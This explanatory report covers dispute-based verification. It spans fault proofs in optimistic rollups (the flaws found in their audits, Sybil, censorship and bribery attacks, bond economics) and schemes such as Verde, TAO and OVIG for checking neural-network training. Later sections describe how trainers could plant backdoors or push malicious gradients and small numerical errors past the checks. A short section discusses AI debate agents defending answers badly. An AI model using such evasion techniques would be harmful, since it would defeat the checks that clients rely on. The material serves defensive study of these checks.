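Optimism began testing its dispute system on a public test network in March 2024, and the team reported that every dispute game resolved correctly. But within days of the start, engineers at Offchain Labs, which develops the rival Arbitrum, found two serious flaws in the system. Offchain Labs' *Security Disclosure* explains that an attacker could have forced the system to accept a fraudulent history, and that the company supplied working exploit code to prove it. Correct results are weak evidence of safety if nobody in those games was trying to exploit a flaw.

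After fixing these two, Optimism opened the system on its main network on June 10, 2024, as announced in Optimism's *Permissionless Fault Proofs and Stage 1 Arrive to the OP Stack* (2024). Two months later, audits turned up more problems and the Optimism Foundation closed it again. Only one trusted party, run by the developer OP Labs, could now post claims. Mofi, in *Upgrade Proposal #10*, lists the flaws, which nobody had exploited. Several show how a dispute can go wrong even if the logic of bisection is sound:

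- The contract was given the wrong block number. If an honest validator had made a true claim about block 13, an attacker could defeat it with a valid trace that ran on to block 14. The auditors' finding ranked as high severity, partly because the attack did not require playing the game to its last move.
- Memory addresses could wrap around to zero, which in theory let an attacker overwrite the program while it was running. Mofi doubted that this was feasible in practice but still rated it high.
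- An attacker could ask Ethereum to perform one of the built-in operations while paying for too little computation. The operation would fail, and the error message could replace the correct answer in the record.
- The machine on Ethereum got one MIPS instruction wrong. The instruction shifts a number to the right by an amount held in a register, of which only the lowest five bits should count. The contract used the other bits as well.

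The last of these is an error in the one-step checker. If the validators' software follows the MIPS standard and the contract does not, an honest validator can reach the disputed instruction with the right answer and lose. Optimism rated this flaw low severity, and one participant in the forum discussion asked why.

The upgrade to fix the flaws and reopen the system was scheduled for September 11. Meanwhile, users with pending withdrawals had to start again, and some faced a 13-day wait. The auditors had not reviewed the fixes. One of the delegates whose support the proposal needed wrote that it was too technical for them to vouch for, and that they would trust the auditors and developers.

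Flaws have continued to surface since then. In April 2026, Optimism released a required update with important security fixes for op-challenger, software that honest validators use. Arbitrum's BoLD did better. Trail of Bits' *Offchain BoLD* (2024) reports that five weeks of review work found six issues, one of low severity and the rest informational. One was a mistake in the test code that hid a failing test.

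### Who can overrule a dispute

Optimism's *Vulnerability disclosure* describes a policy of assuming that the proof system has bugs, so Optimism does not rely on the one-step checker being correct. After a dispute ends, nobody can withdraw money based on its outcome until a further delay, called the air gap, has passed. Monitoring software compares the outcome with the state that ordinary Optimism computers have calculated. If they differ, designated people can cancel that dispute or restrict the posting of claims to a trusted party, as they did in 2024. An attacker must also deposit about 300 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to take a dispute to its last step, and loses the deposit if the dispute is cancelled.

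OP Labs trusted these safeguards enough not to require an audit of the dispute contracts or the MIPS machine. It reasoned that a bug there could cause delay or embarrassment but not the loss of users' funds. This is reasonable as long as the people with override powers are honest and alert, but users then have to rely on those people as well as on the protocol. One commenter on the 2024 proposal objected that frequent use of the fallback would defeat the purpose of open disputes.

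The people in charge can at least tell when a dispute has gone wrong, because they can run the computation themselves. Ethereum can't execute all of a rollup's transactions, but anyone with a suitable server can. The human overseers here have far more computing power than the referee they are correcting.

Both rollups have limited these powers but not given them up. Optimism's *Upgrade 16 Proposal* removed every action the Foundation could take alone, except a pause that expires after three months. Arbitrum's Security Council has its two-day grace period. L2BEAT's highest rating, Stage 2, requires that a council act only on bugs that can be proved on the blockchain, such as contracts accepting two contradictory results. It also requires that users get at least 30 days to leave before any upgrade that does not fix such a bug.

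A second, independent program can also reduce the risk, because an error in one program is less likely to appear in the other. The same Optimism upgrade allowed Cannon to run Kona, a Rust alternative to the usual program, which is written in a different language. However, Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* (2026) reports an audit that found three cases in which Kona could disagree with the real chain. At the time, no rollup with open disputes on Optimism's software was using Kona as its main program.

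### The record against real attackers

In these systems, one honest validator is mathematically guaranteed to win if the contract executes each instruction as the validators' software does, the inputs are fixed, nobody can find hash collisions, and the validator's moves reach Ethereum in time. The audits found failures of the first condition, which don't contradict the proof that bisection works.

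There is much less evidence about how the systems hold up against a real attacker. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays an actual dispute through all three levels, but the dispute took place on Sepolia, a test network whose currency has no value. Optimism's early results also came from a test network. On its main network, every claim opens a dispute game whether or not anyone contests it, so the number of games doesn't show how many claims were contested. A participant in the discussion of Mofi's proposal noted that game 1633 was the first after the return to trusted claims. The system had been open for just under ten weeks, and routine claims at one an hour would account for nearly all of the earlier games.

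A reliable count of contested claims on the main networks is hard to find, and none of these records shows an attacker fighting an honest validator down to the one-step proof with real money at stake. The lack of any known theft through a false claim is some evidence that these systems are secure, given how much an attacker could gain. But for much of this period only approved parties could post or dispute claims, and since then a thief would also have had to get past the people who can cancel a result. The record therefore supports the combination of protocol, deposits and human oversight, but can't show how well the protocol would work alone.

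### The move to validity proofs

Some rollups have started to replace bisection with validity proofs, which let a single server show mathematically that its answer is right. People in this field usually call them zero-knowledge (ZK) proofs. In 2017 Teutsch and Reitwießner considered them impractical for most real uses. Many of the systems they looked at had to run the same function thousands of times before checking proofs took less time than redoing the work. Costs have fallen a great deal since. In May 2026 the rollup Celo adopted new proving software that it expected to cut proving time by more than 75% and cost by more than 60% (Celo, 2026).

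Base, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed using Optimism's software, made the switch in May 2026. Base gives two reasons, the delay on withdrawals and the reliance on challengers, and neither concerns finding the disputed step. Under the old system, every withdrawal took at least seven days. Somebody also had to challenge each false claim, and a false state could become final if challengers ran out of money to do so.

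Base's new system combines ZK proofs with cheaper evidence from trusted execution environments. These are sealed-off areas of a processor that sign a statement of what they computed, so relying on them means trusting the hardware. The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* reports that either kind of evidence can finalise a claim. If the two agree, a withdrawal can take as little as one day, and if they conflict, the ZK proof prevails. A challenger can still dispute a claim by submitting proof that one of the intermediate states behind it is wrong.

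Other designs, such as Celo's, keep the optimistic rule that a claim stands unless someone objects, but use a ZK proof to settle the objection. Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups* describes a similar plan by the rollup Fuel, in which several provers process the whole disputed block without bisection. Optimism (2026) announced in February that validity proofs would become the standard for rollups built with its software, with instant withdrawals as the eventual goal. According to its documentation, Arbitrum still uses BoLD.

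A ZK validity proof shows that a particular program produced a result, so it protects a rollup only if that program follows the rollup's rules. Celo's proving software depends on Kona, and in April 2026 Celo had to fix two flaws that came from Kona. In one of them, the program started from a string of zeros instead of the agreed state, so a dishonest party could have produced a proof with the wrong starting point.

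## One honest party against many dishonest ones

Anyone can open any number of accounts on a blockchain, so one attacker can post a hundred false claims under a hundred names (a Sybil attack). The honest party can refute every claim, but each refutation takes time, computing power and money for transaction fees, and the honest party may run out of these. Donno (2024), in *Fraud proofs war*, explains that exhaustion attacks, in which the attacker tries to outlast the defenders economically, greatly complicate designers' early expectation that a single honest challenger would be enough to protect a rollup. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* therefore limits BoLD's guarantee to disputes with at least one "non-resource-exhausted honest party".

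### One at a time or all at once

Canetti and colleagues proposed two ways to handle more than two servers. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) describes the choice between them as one between delay and effort. In the first, the parties play a series of rounds, each of which eliminates one dishonest party, so a hundred false claims can take a hundred rounds, or almost two years if each round lasts a week. In the second, each party simultaneously plays every other party it disagrees with. The dispute ends after one round, but an honest party facing a hundred false claims must run a hundred disputes at once, and the attacker can always add more.

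Neither scheme reduces the total work. Nehab and Teixeira calculate that when the disputes run in sequence, the referee's work and each party's work grow in proportion to the number of parties. This hardly matters to a client who has hired three servers, but an open network has no limit on the number of parties. A rollup can set one by admitting only approved validators, as Arbitrum did for years, but then its users have to trust those validators.

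If claims were paired off and the loser of each pair dropped out, false claims could eliminate each other and the honest party would face fewer disputes. In the original protocol, however, this lets an attacker eliminate the true claim. With 99 false claims and one true one, 50 claims would remain after the first round and 25 after the second, and the honest party would have taken part in only two disputes.

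### Losing on purpose

In the protocol for two servers, a party commits only to its final state. An attacker can therefore post the true result and then defend it badly, which Nehab and colleagues call a false-flag attack. In the sum of squares from the start of this report, the true total is 14. Suppose an attacker uses one account to claim 14 and another to claim 15, and both accounts report (3, 6) as the state after step 2, where the true state is (3, 5). The referee then checks only step 3. Since 6 + 9 is 15, it rules against the account that claimed 14.

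The referee ruled correctly on that step, but it must not conclude that 14 is wrong. It can only disqualify the account that defended 14. Every honest party must then post and defend its own claim, because it can't tell whether others who posted the same result are honest.

Arbitrum's first dispute system allowed each validator only one dispute at a time, which left it open to a severe version of this attack. Arbitrum describes an attacker with N accounts, one backing a false claim and the rest backing the true one. The attacker arranges for the first account to face all the others before it faces an honest validator, and the others deliberately lose to it as slowly as possible. This delays the result by about 2N challenge periods and costs the attacker N deposits. With ten accounts and a challenge period of a week, the delay is about twenty weeks. Arbitrum could have avoided this delay by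 running all the disputes at once, but M honest validators would then have needed M separate deposits and had to play M × N disputes. Arbitrum instead limited participation to a list of just over ten well-known parties.

History commitments, which Nehab and Teixeira introduced to rollup disputes in 2022 and Arbitrum developed independently, solve the problem. A party commits to every state hash in its trace, and whenever it bisects, it must reveal the two hashes that combine to give the hash it has already posted. In the four-state Merkle tree from the start of this report, a party that posted the root r must reveal e and f, since any other pair that hashes to r would be a hash collision. A party that posts the true commitment can therefore no longer misreport the hashes under it.

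They can still stop responding. But a true claim has only one valid next move, and anyone who has run the program can work it out, so an honest validator can make the move instead. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, an essay by a contributor to Cartesi, the project behind Nehab and Teixeira's tournament, describes this as a change from revealing liars to revealing lies. The referee can now eliminate a claim for good, whoever posted it, and honest parties can share the defense of a claim without having to trust one another.

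### Why the clock runs for a week

The referee cannot tell a party that refuses to move from one whose moves are being blocked, so deadlines have to allow for censorship. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* explains that the usual one-week deadline is meant to outlast an attacker who controls enough of Ethereum's stake to decide which blocks become part of the chain.

If each move had a one-week deadline, one dispute could last several dozen weeks. Arbitrum's first system used a chess clock instead. Each side gets a total allowance that runs down only on its turn, and a side that uses it up loses. The allowance is a week to allow for censorship plus the few hours an honest party needs to make its moves. The honest party therefore has enough time whether an attacker spreads the censorship over many moves or uses it all on one. A dispute can last up to two challenge periods, because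 a dishonest side can let its own clock run down and use censorship to run down the other side's.

An attacker without control of Ethereum could still bribe the people who assemble its blocks. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* models this as a bidding game. The defender must get N moves into the chain within T blocks and has a budget of D. For each block, the defender offers a fee for including the next move, and the attacker, who has a budget of A, sees the offer and can match it to keep the move out. Whoever wins the block pays their own bid. The attacker can force a win exactly when

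A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N.

The defender's best strategy is to offer D/N in every block, so that it can afford all N moves. To stop it, the attacker must win T − N + 1 blocks and pay at least D/N for each. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, so a one-week challenge period contains 50,400 blocks. If the defender needs 50 moves, the attacker's budget must be about 1,007 times as large as the defender's. A one-day challenge period would reduce this ratio to about 143.

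This model assumes that everyone who assembles a block takes the higher bid. About 2% of them instead follow Ethereum's default rule of including the transactions that pay the most per unit of computation. To keep a move out of one of their blocks, the attacker has to fill the rest of the block with transactions that pay more, which costs many times the defender's fee. If several people helped choose each block's transactions, as one proposed change to Ethereum would allow, the attacker's cost would rise almost in proportion to the number of people.

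### Four ways to arrange the disputes

A long clock protects the honest party from censorship, but each extra round of disputes may then add another week. Four designs handle this trade-off differently.

Permissionless Refereed Tournaments, Nehab and Teixeira's design, pairs off the claims and eliminates half of them in each round. The honest side plays one match at a time, so the resources it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of false claims. However, the clocks restart each round. Arbitrum calculates that eight false claims could delay the result by four weeks without censorship and five weeks with it. These figures assume that the parties commit to every state from the start. If they commit to widely spaced states and fill in the gaps later, as Arbitrum's validators do, each match can start its own tournament, and eight false claims could delay the result by sixteen weeks.

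BoLD, which Arbitrum uses today, runs all the disputes at once. It finishes within two challenge periods no matter how many false claims there are, but the honest side's costs can grow in proportion to that number. Each claim requires a bond, a deposit that its owner loses if the claim is false. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* lists bonds of 3,600 ETH for a claim about the whole history and 555 and 79 ETH for claims at the two finer levels.

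Optimism's game also runs all disputes at once but has no history commitments. Anyone may counter any claim, including one that is itself a counter, and must post a bond for every move. A claim fails if at least one counter to it survives. If someone defends a true claim badly, an honest player can correct this by countering the bad move. But the honest side has to answer every false move, and an attacker can automate making them.

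Dave, Cartesi's later design, goes back to rounds but makes them short. It divides the claims into small groups, typically of four, and in each round every claim plays the others in its group. A claim that doesn't win its group gets a mark against it, and with the recommended settings, 21 marks eliminate it. Putting a mark against the honest claim takes at least eight hours of censorship, so an attacker with only a week of it can't eliminate that claim. Dave thus spreads a single week's allowance for censorship over the whole dispute. It also uses validity proofs to check the last step, so that step can contain many instructions. This leaves fewer states to hash, which makes it practical for a party to commit to its whole history at once.

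*The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* compares what the honest side would need to withstand an attacker who burns a million ETH:

| Design | Bond | Other expenses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single level | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 20 weeks |
| BoLD, as deployed | 3,600 ETH | 150,000 ETH | 1 week |
| Optimism's game | 0.08 ETH | 1,000,000 ETH | 1 week |
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 3 weeks |

The honest side gets these expenses back after it wins, but it must have the money when the attack happens. In their paper, Nehab and colleagues state the requirement as a share of what the attacker is willing to lose: at least 13.4% for BoLD and 51% for Optimism. The figure for BoLD matches the size of the bonds. An attacker who posts a false claim and defends it at the second level puts up 3,600 + 555 = 4,155 ETH. The honest side must match only the 555, which is 13.4% of that total. If the dispute goes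 on to the third level, each side adds 79 ETH and the share rises to 15%, as in the table. (The paper also says that an attacker with 6.5 times the honest side's funds could win. This is the ratio of 3,600 to 555, and a share of 13.4% would make it about 7.5.)

Arbitrum says it chose its bonds so that an attacker would pay ten times as much as the honest side. Defending against a $1 billion attack would then take about $100 million. Few people have that much money available, so Arbitrum provides contracts that let strangers pool funds behind a claim. The bonds could favor the honest side more strongly, but this quickly becomes expensive. In an example from *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a dispute costs $1,000 in computing and fees. With three levels, a tenfold advantage requires a top bond of $1 million, and a hundredfold advantage requires $1 billion.

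Nehab and colleagues say that Dave settles disputes within 2 to 5 challenge periods. They calculate that, with the recommended settings and no censorship, a dispute takes about three weeks against 16 false claims and six weeks against four billion. A full week of censorship can stretch this to between five and eight weeks. A proposed change would cut each round from 18 hours to 10 and almost halve the delays when there is no censorship, but Nehab and colleagues have not proved that its worst case is as good as they expect.

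### Which version of BoLD to compare

All the comparisons so far that favor Dave come from Cartesi's side. Shoup, one of BoLD's designers, replies in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that Dave should be compared with single-level BoLD. BoLD needs three levels because its last step is a single instruction. If BoLD used validity proofs for a larger last step, as Dave does, it would need only one level.

Shoup then works out what single-level BoLD would cost the honest side. Let T be the attacker's budget, B the bond and P the cost of playing one dispute to the end. The attacker can afford T/B false claims, so the honest side needs at most (T/B) × P for the disputes plus B for its own bond. A larger bond reduces the number of false claims but increases the amount the honest side must post. The total is lowest when B = √(TP), which makes it 2√(TP). For a budget of 3 million ETH and disputes that cost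 1.3 ETH each, the bond is about 2,000 ETH and the total about 4,000 ETH, or 0.13% of the attacker's budget.

Nehab and colleagues arrive at the same total for single-level BoLD, so the two sides disagree more about which version matters than about the numbers. Shoup's comparison is the right one for judging the two designs, but the three-level version is what matters to someone with money in Arbitrum today. Even single-level BoLD needs far more than Dave's 10 ETH for an attack of this size, because its costs grow with the square root of the attacker's budget, while Dave's grow with the logarithm.

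Shoup mainly objects that delaying Dave costs very little. Even with the faster rounds and no censorship, one false claim adds 1.75 days to the usual week, and eight add five days. Under BoLD, false claims alone add only a few hours. Dave's proposed bond is 3 ETH. Shoup estimates that a 1.75-day delay would cost users about 200 ETH in lost interest if they wanted to withdraw a million ETH at once. In a later exchange with a reader, Shoup put the cost at 1.4 ETH for an ordinary week's withdrawals and 24 ETH for one of the largest recent ones, and conceded that the right bond was hard to determine.

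The contest over resources may be avoidable. Shoup also describes a hybrid in which the honest side plays the ordinary game against a few false claims but switches to a validity proof of the entire result if there are ten or more. Its total costs then stay below 2 ETH however many claims the attacker posts. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) instead uses the attacker's losses to pay for the defense. It settles the disputes in rounds and pays out the winnings from each round before the next begins, so the honest side can afford roughly twice as many disputes in each new round.

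### Who pays for checking

An honest party with enough money and time can still miss a false claim if it isn't checking. Checking a rollup means running all its transactions, which earns nothing as long as every claim is correct. Each validator is therefore tempted to leave the work to the others, and if they all do, a false claim can be accepted. TrueBit addressed this by planting errors and rewarding whoever found them. Most rollups simply promise the cheat's deposit to whoever wins the challenge.

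Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, shows how a dishonest proposer can get around this. The proposer also controls a validator account. When an honest validator challenges the false claim, the proposer uses this second account to challenge it too and win first, so the honest validator gets nothing for its work. If the winner receives a share α of the deposit D, the proposer loses only (1 − α)D. Lee finds that α is close to 1 in most rollups, so a failed attempt costs the proposer very little.

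A cheat without a second account can auction off the right to win the challenge. The prize is worth nearly the same to every validator, so they bid almost its full value. In Lee's model, n validators value the prize at amounts spread evenly over a narrow range of width μ. The winner expects to keep μ/(n + 1) minus the cost of taking part, and the losers pay that cost and receive nothing. A larger reward attracts more bidders and leaves the winner even less. Lee suggests holding the reward in escrow, or having challengers submit sealed commitments and reveal them later.

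Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether any reward can meet two goals at once. Honest challengers should not lose money on average, and a cheat who is caught should lose at least a set share of the deposit, even with up to half of the challengers on the cheat's side. If only one challenger can win, the answer depends on who decides the order of the challenges:

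- If the proposer sells first place, the cheat's partners can outbid everyone at no real cost, because the money stays within the group. Honest challengers always lose what they spent on checking.
- If an outside block builder sells first place, competition pushes the price up to the value of the prize. The winner has nothing left to cover the cost of checking.
- If the order is random, the reward has to cover the checking costs of all the challengers, since each of them has only a small chance of winning. This works for small groups.

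Splitting the reward equally among all valid challengers makes both goals possible. Suppose the deposit is 100 ETH, twenty challengers have costs of up to 1 ETH each, and a cheat should lose at least 60 ETH. The reward must be at least 20 ETH to cover the challengers' costs. It can be at most 80 ETH, because the cheat's partners may get half of it back. The deposit still has to grow with the number of challengers, and the model covers only one stage, whereas a real dispute has many.

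In Arbitrum, defenders who put up bonds in a dispute share only 1% of what the attacker loses, and the rest goes to the treasury. Arbitrum explains that with larger rewards, an attacker could sometimes profit by posting the honest bonds as well. The small reward keeps cheating expensive, but it gives people little reason to check for it beyond wanting the rollup to work.

Even a well-designed reward pays out only after somebody has cheated, whereas an attention test can pay or penalise validators during the long periods when nobody does. In Lee's *Looking for Attention* (2025), after a proposer posts the root of the Merkle tree over the rollup's state, the rollup's contract occasionally picks a validator at random. That validator must reply with the two hashes directly below the root, which it will know if it has computed the state itself. A validator that doesn't answer pays a penalty, and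 a wrong answer starts a dispute. According to Lee's model, penalties of under $1,000 and tests on fewer than 1% of claims are enough to keep all validators attentive and proposers honest. The model assumes that all validators have the same costs. In practice, a lazy validator might get the two hashes from someone who has done the work.

One operator can also register under many identities and do the work once for all of them. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) examines how many independent operators a reward can support. Let c be the cost of running a node and d the cost of adding one more identity to it. If the total reward doesn't shrink as more identities join, an arrangement with one identity per operator is stable only if there are at most 1 + 2d/c operators. For example, if an extra identity costs half as much as a node, the limit is two. When identities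 are cheap, an existing operator can collect more of the reward by adding them than a newcomer can by setting up a node.

For Arbitrum's main chain, Anchuri and colleagues measured a cost of $0.91 per hour for each extra identity, which is enough to support only two independent operators. They raise the limit to 29 by making each identity prove that it knows an execution record sixteen times as long, which costs more to compute. A reward that shrinks once there are too many identities can also raise the limit to 30 at the original cost. Both results assume that operators don't outsource their work.

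### Both sides have to play

In debate training, the trainer runs both agents and requires each of them to respond, so neither can save effort by not taking part. An agent is also rewarded whenever it finds a flaw, because finding one wins the game. A problem like unpaid checking could still arise if one agent nearly always gave true answers, since its opponent would get little practice at catching real errors. The trainer can plant errors, as TrueBit does, by assigning one agent a false answer. Irving and colleagues did this in their digit experiment. After training, someone still has to decide whether to pay for a second agent and a judge each time the system answers a question.

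A debate has only two participants, so an attacker can't multiply its accounts, but a debater can still put a hundred doubtful statements into one argument. Making a statement often takes less effort than checking it, and debaters don't have to post a bond for each one. Limits on length help, and so does the rule that exposing a single flaw is enough to win. The honest side in a rollup must defeat every rival claim, but a debater only has to find one statement that it can show to be false, and it can choose the easiest one to refute.

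An agent trained to win has no reason to lose on purpose, but it may still defend a true answer badly. In a rollup, history commitments prevent bad defenses because a true claim has only one valid next move, which anyone can compute. In ordinary language, a true answer can be defended in many ways, some of them weak, so when an agent loses, the judge can't be sure whether its answer was wrong or it argued poorly.

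## Checking the training of a neural network

The programs behind optimistic rollups use whole-number arithmetic, so any two processors that follow the rules get the same result. Training a neural network is also a long computation that most people cannot afford to repeat, but its arithmetic can give different results on different processors. A customer who pays a company to train a model risks the company stopping early or planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret input triggers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to this problem, with two or more trainers in place of the servers.

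The client could instead demand a mathematical proof of correct training, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes. Refereed delegation at least doubles the computation, because two trainers do the same work, and Verde keeps the total below ten times the original amount. However, refereed delegation needs honest trainers to get identical results, and on ordinary hardware they often don't.

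### Why two honest trainers disagree

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. The sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 then depends on the order of addition:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000.
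- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Two different GPUs, the kind of chip that does most training, can both follow the floating-point standard and still get different answers to the same sum. A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel units and then combines the partial sums, and different GPUs do this in different orders. The answers usually differ only in their last digits, but each training step starts from the result of the one before. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that the discrepancies can accumulate over a run and produce a model that behaves differently.

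*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) describes further reasons why different machines get different results. Some hardware rounds once when it computes a × b + c, and some rounds twice. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Random number generators from different manufacturers produce different numbers from the same seed. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, but it only makes results repeatable on one machine, not across different machines.

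### Fixing the order

Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps (short for reproducible operators) that performs floating-point operations in the same order on all supported hardware. When two matrices are multiplied, each entry in the result is a sum of many products. The entries are independent, so RepOps computes them in parallel and in any order, but it adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order. To generate random numbers, Arun and colleagues use the deterministic generators built into existing software. A later version of RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the numbers no longer depend on how the hardware divides the work.

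A fixed order leaves part of a GPU idle. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer programs took with RepOps than with the usual optimized routines, on NVIDIA GPUs and at 32-bit precision:

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
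| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The overhead tends to be worst for small matrices, because RepOps has less work to do in parallel. For large matrices, the paper reports an overhead of less than 30% in its introduction, but about 35% on a T4 and 60 to 70% on an RTX 3090 in its detailed results. These experiments measure how long the arithmetic takes, not how long disputes take, and they cover only programs that run on a single GPU.

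Large models are trained on many GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, which developed RepOps, extended the method to a cluster of 48 GPUs. They fixed the order of the training documents so that it doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, and they fixed the order in which the GPUs combine their results. They then trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on a single ordinary machine and compare the result bit for bit.

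Donaghy and colleagues put the compute required at about five times that of optimized training. This comparison excludes hashing the state after every step, which the real run included. With hashing, their figures imply a factor of about 6.7. Partly because of this overhead, they trained on a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and their model averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo.

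There are other ways to get identical results. Integers add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports bit-identical language-model outputs on two different types of processor, but only for running models, not training them. According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), the method in *Hawkeye* reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. A referee could then check a GPU's work without owning one.

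### From a training run to one operation

In Verde, the state consists of the model's parameters and the optimizer state, which is the record of past adjustments that the training method keeps. In each step, the network processes a batch of examples, works out how each parameter affected its errors, and adjusts the parameters. Hashing the state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds, so the trainers avoid doing it after every step. Like Arbitrum's validators, they save checkpoints at wide intervals and fill in the gaps only in a dispute. With 20 checkpoints per level, a dispute over a run of 8,000 steps would go as follows:

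1. Each trainer has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps and sends the referee the hashes. The referee finds the first one that differs.
2. Both trainers rerun the 400 steps that lead up to it, this time with a checkpoint every 20 steps, and the referee again finds the first difference.
3. They rerun those 20 steps and hash the state after each one. The referee now has a single step that starts from an agreed state and has two claimed results.

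Each trainer has rerun 420 steps, about 5% of the job. As in TrueBit, sending many hashes at once reduces the number of rounds. For Llama-8B, storing 20 checkpoints of the parameters takes a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints per level, the trainers would rerun about 1% of the job but would need a few terabytes of storage.

Even a single step of a large model is too much for a weak referee, so the trainers narrow the dispute further. A training step can be drawn as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation such as a matrix multiplication, and the connections carry tensors (arrays of numbers) from one node to the next. For every node, each trainer records the operation, its connections, and the hashes of the tensors that go in and come out. The hash that a trainer gave for the end of the step is the Merkle root over these records, which commits the trainer to them. The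 referee compares the two lists of records, finds the first node where they differ, and asks both trainers to reveal that record in full. There are three cases:

- **The operation or its connections differ.** The referee knows which model the client specified and checks which record matches it.
- **The inputs differ.** If the input belongs to the state at the start of the step, such as a parameter, the referee asks for a Merkle proof against the agreed hash of that state. Only the honest trainer can supply one. If the input comes from an earlier node, the referee looks up that node's output, which both trainers have already accepted.
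- **Only the outputs differ.** The referee gets the input tensors and runs the operation itself. If the operation is too large, the parties can divide it further. The largest one in most language models breaks down into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

The referee does arithmetic only in the last case. Arun and colleagues estimate that this arithmetic takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. It is still difficult to do in a smart contract because Ethereum's virtual machine has no built-in floating-point arithmetic, and they left a smart-contract version to future work.

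Running the full training a second time wastes computation when nobody cheats. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes an alternative in which one trainer does the whole job and a verifier reruns only one randomly chosen stretch between two checkpoints. A trainer who cheats in only a few places will probably escape detection, so the penalty must be far larger than the payment for the job.

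### Accepting results that are close enough

Several groups prefer to keep fast, ordinary GPU code and accept results that agree within a tolerance. The referee then can't rely on hashes, because a difference in one digit changes the hash, and the search would end at a harmless rounding error. The referee can instead compare the numbers and treat close states as equal, but this undermines the argument for bisection.

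In the two-server protocol, the last step starts from one state that both sides accept. If states only have to match within a tolerance, the two sides may start that step from slightly different states, and a large gap between their results may only mean that the step magnified this difference. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an extreme case in text generation, where a tiny numerical error can change one token and cause the rest of the text to diverge completely.

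With a tolerance, the final result can also be wrong even when every step passes the referee's check. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 per step. Honest rounding errors of that size point in random directions and mostly cancel, so after 10,000 steps they typically add up to about 0.1. A dishonest trainer who errs by 0.001 in the same direction every time ends up 10 away from the correct result, and the referee can't reject any of the steps. Real training can magnify or shrink earlier errors, but a dishonest trainer can also choose the errors that do the most damage.

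Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, keep a dispute game despite these problems. Their protocol checks whether a trained model was run correctly. They ran several models on four types of GPU, measured how much the results of each operation varied, and set a threshold for each operation. In a dispute, the challenger picks the first part of the computation graph whose output differs by more than its threshold, and the two sides keep dividing that part until one operation with committed inputs remains. If its output breaks a mathematical limit on rounding error, the provider loses. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output meets the much tighter measured threshold.

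Yao and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could combine small permitted errors in many operations to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. When the errors only had to stay within a worst-case limit, up to 58.6% of the attacks on the language model BERT-large succeeded. A tighter limit, which holds with high probability, stopped the attacks on BERT-large but let through up to 2.4% of those on the larger Qwen3-8B. No attack succeeded under the measured thresholds, even when Yao and colleagues loosened them threefold. This is good evidence that the thresholds stop this kind of attack, but it doesn't rule out a better one. The thresholds also depend on a committee with an honest majority, an assumption that refereed delegation was designed to avoid. Yao and colleagues say that the game could be extended to training by first finding the earliest bad step, but they did not test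 this.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks training without searching for a first disagreement. A committee reruns randomly chosen stretches and compares gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each parameter, with a boundary measured on honest runs. In one test, the attacker added as much of a malicious gradient as the check would allow. The attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions of Qwen3-4B without a check and none with OVIG. An older method measures the distance between the final parameters instead. It stopped the attack when the committee checked every step separately, but the attack succeeded every time when each stretch was 2,000 steps long.

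OVIG's guarantee covers only deviations that push the gradients past the boundary, and only in the stretches that the committee reruns. If the committee reruns 5% of the stretches, a trainer who cheats in one has a 95% chance of escaping. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit to make cheating unprofitable, but that may not deter someone who badly wants a backdoor in the model. They also assume that most of the committee is honest and that the boundary was measured honestly, and they acknowledge that the boundary may not hold after large changes to the model or hardware.

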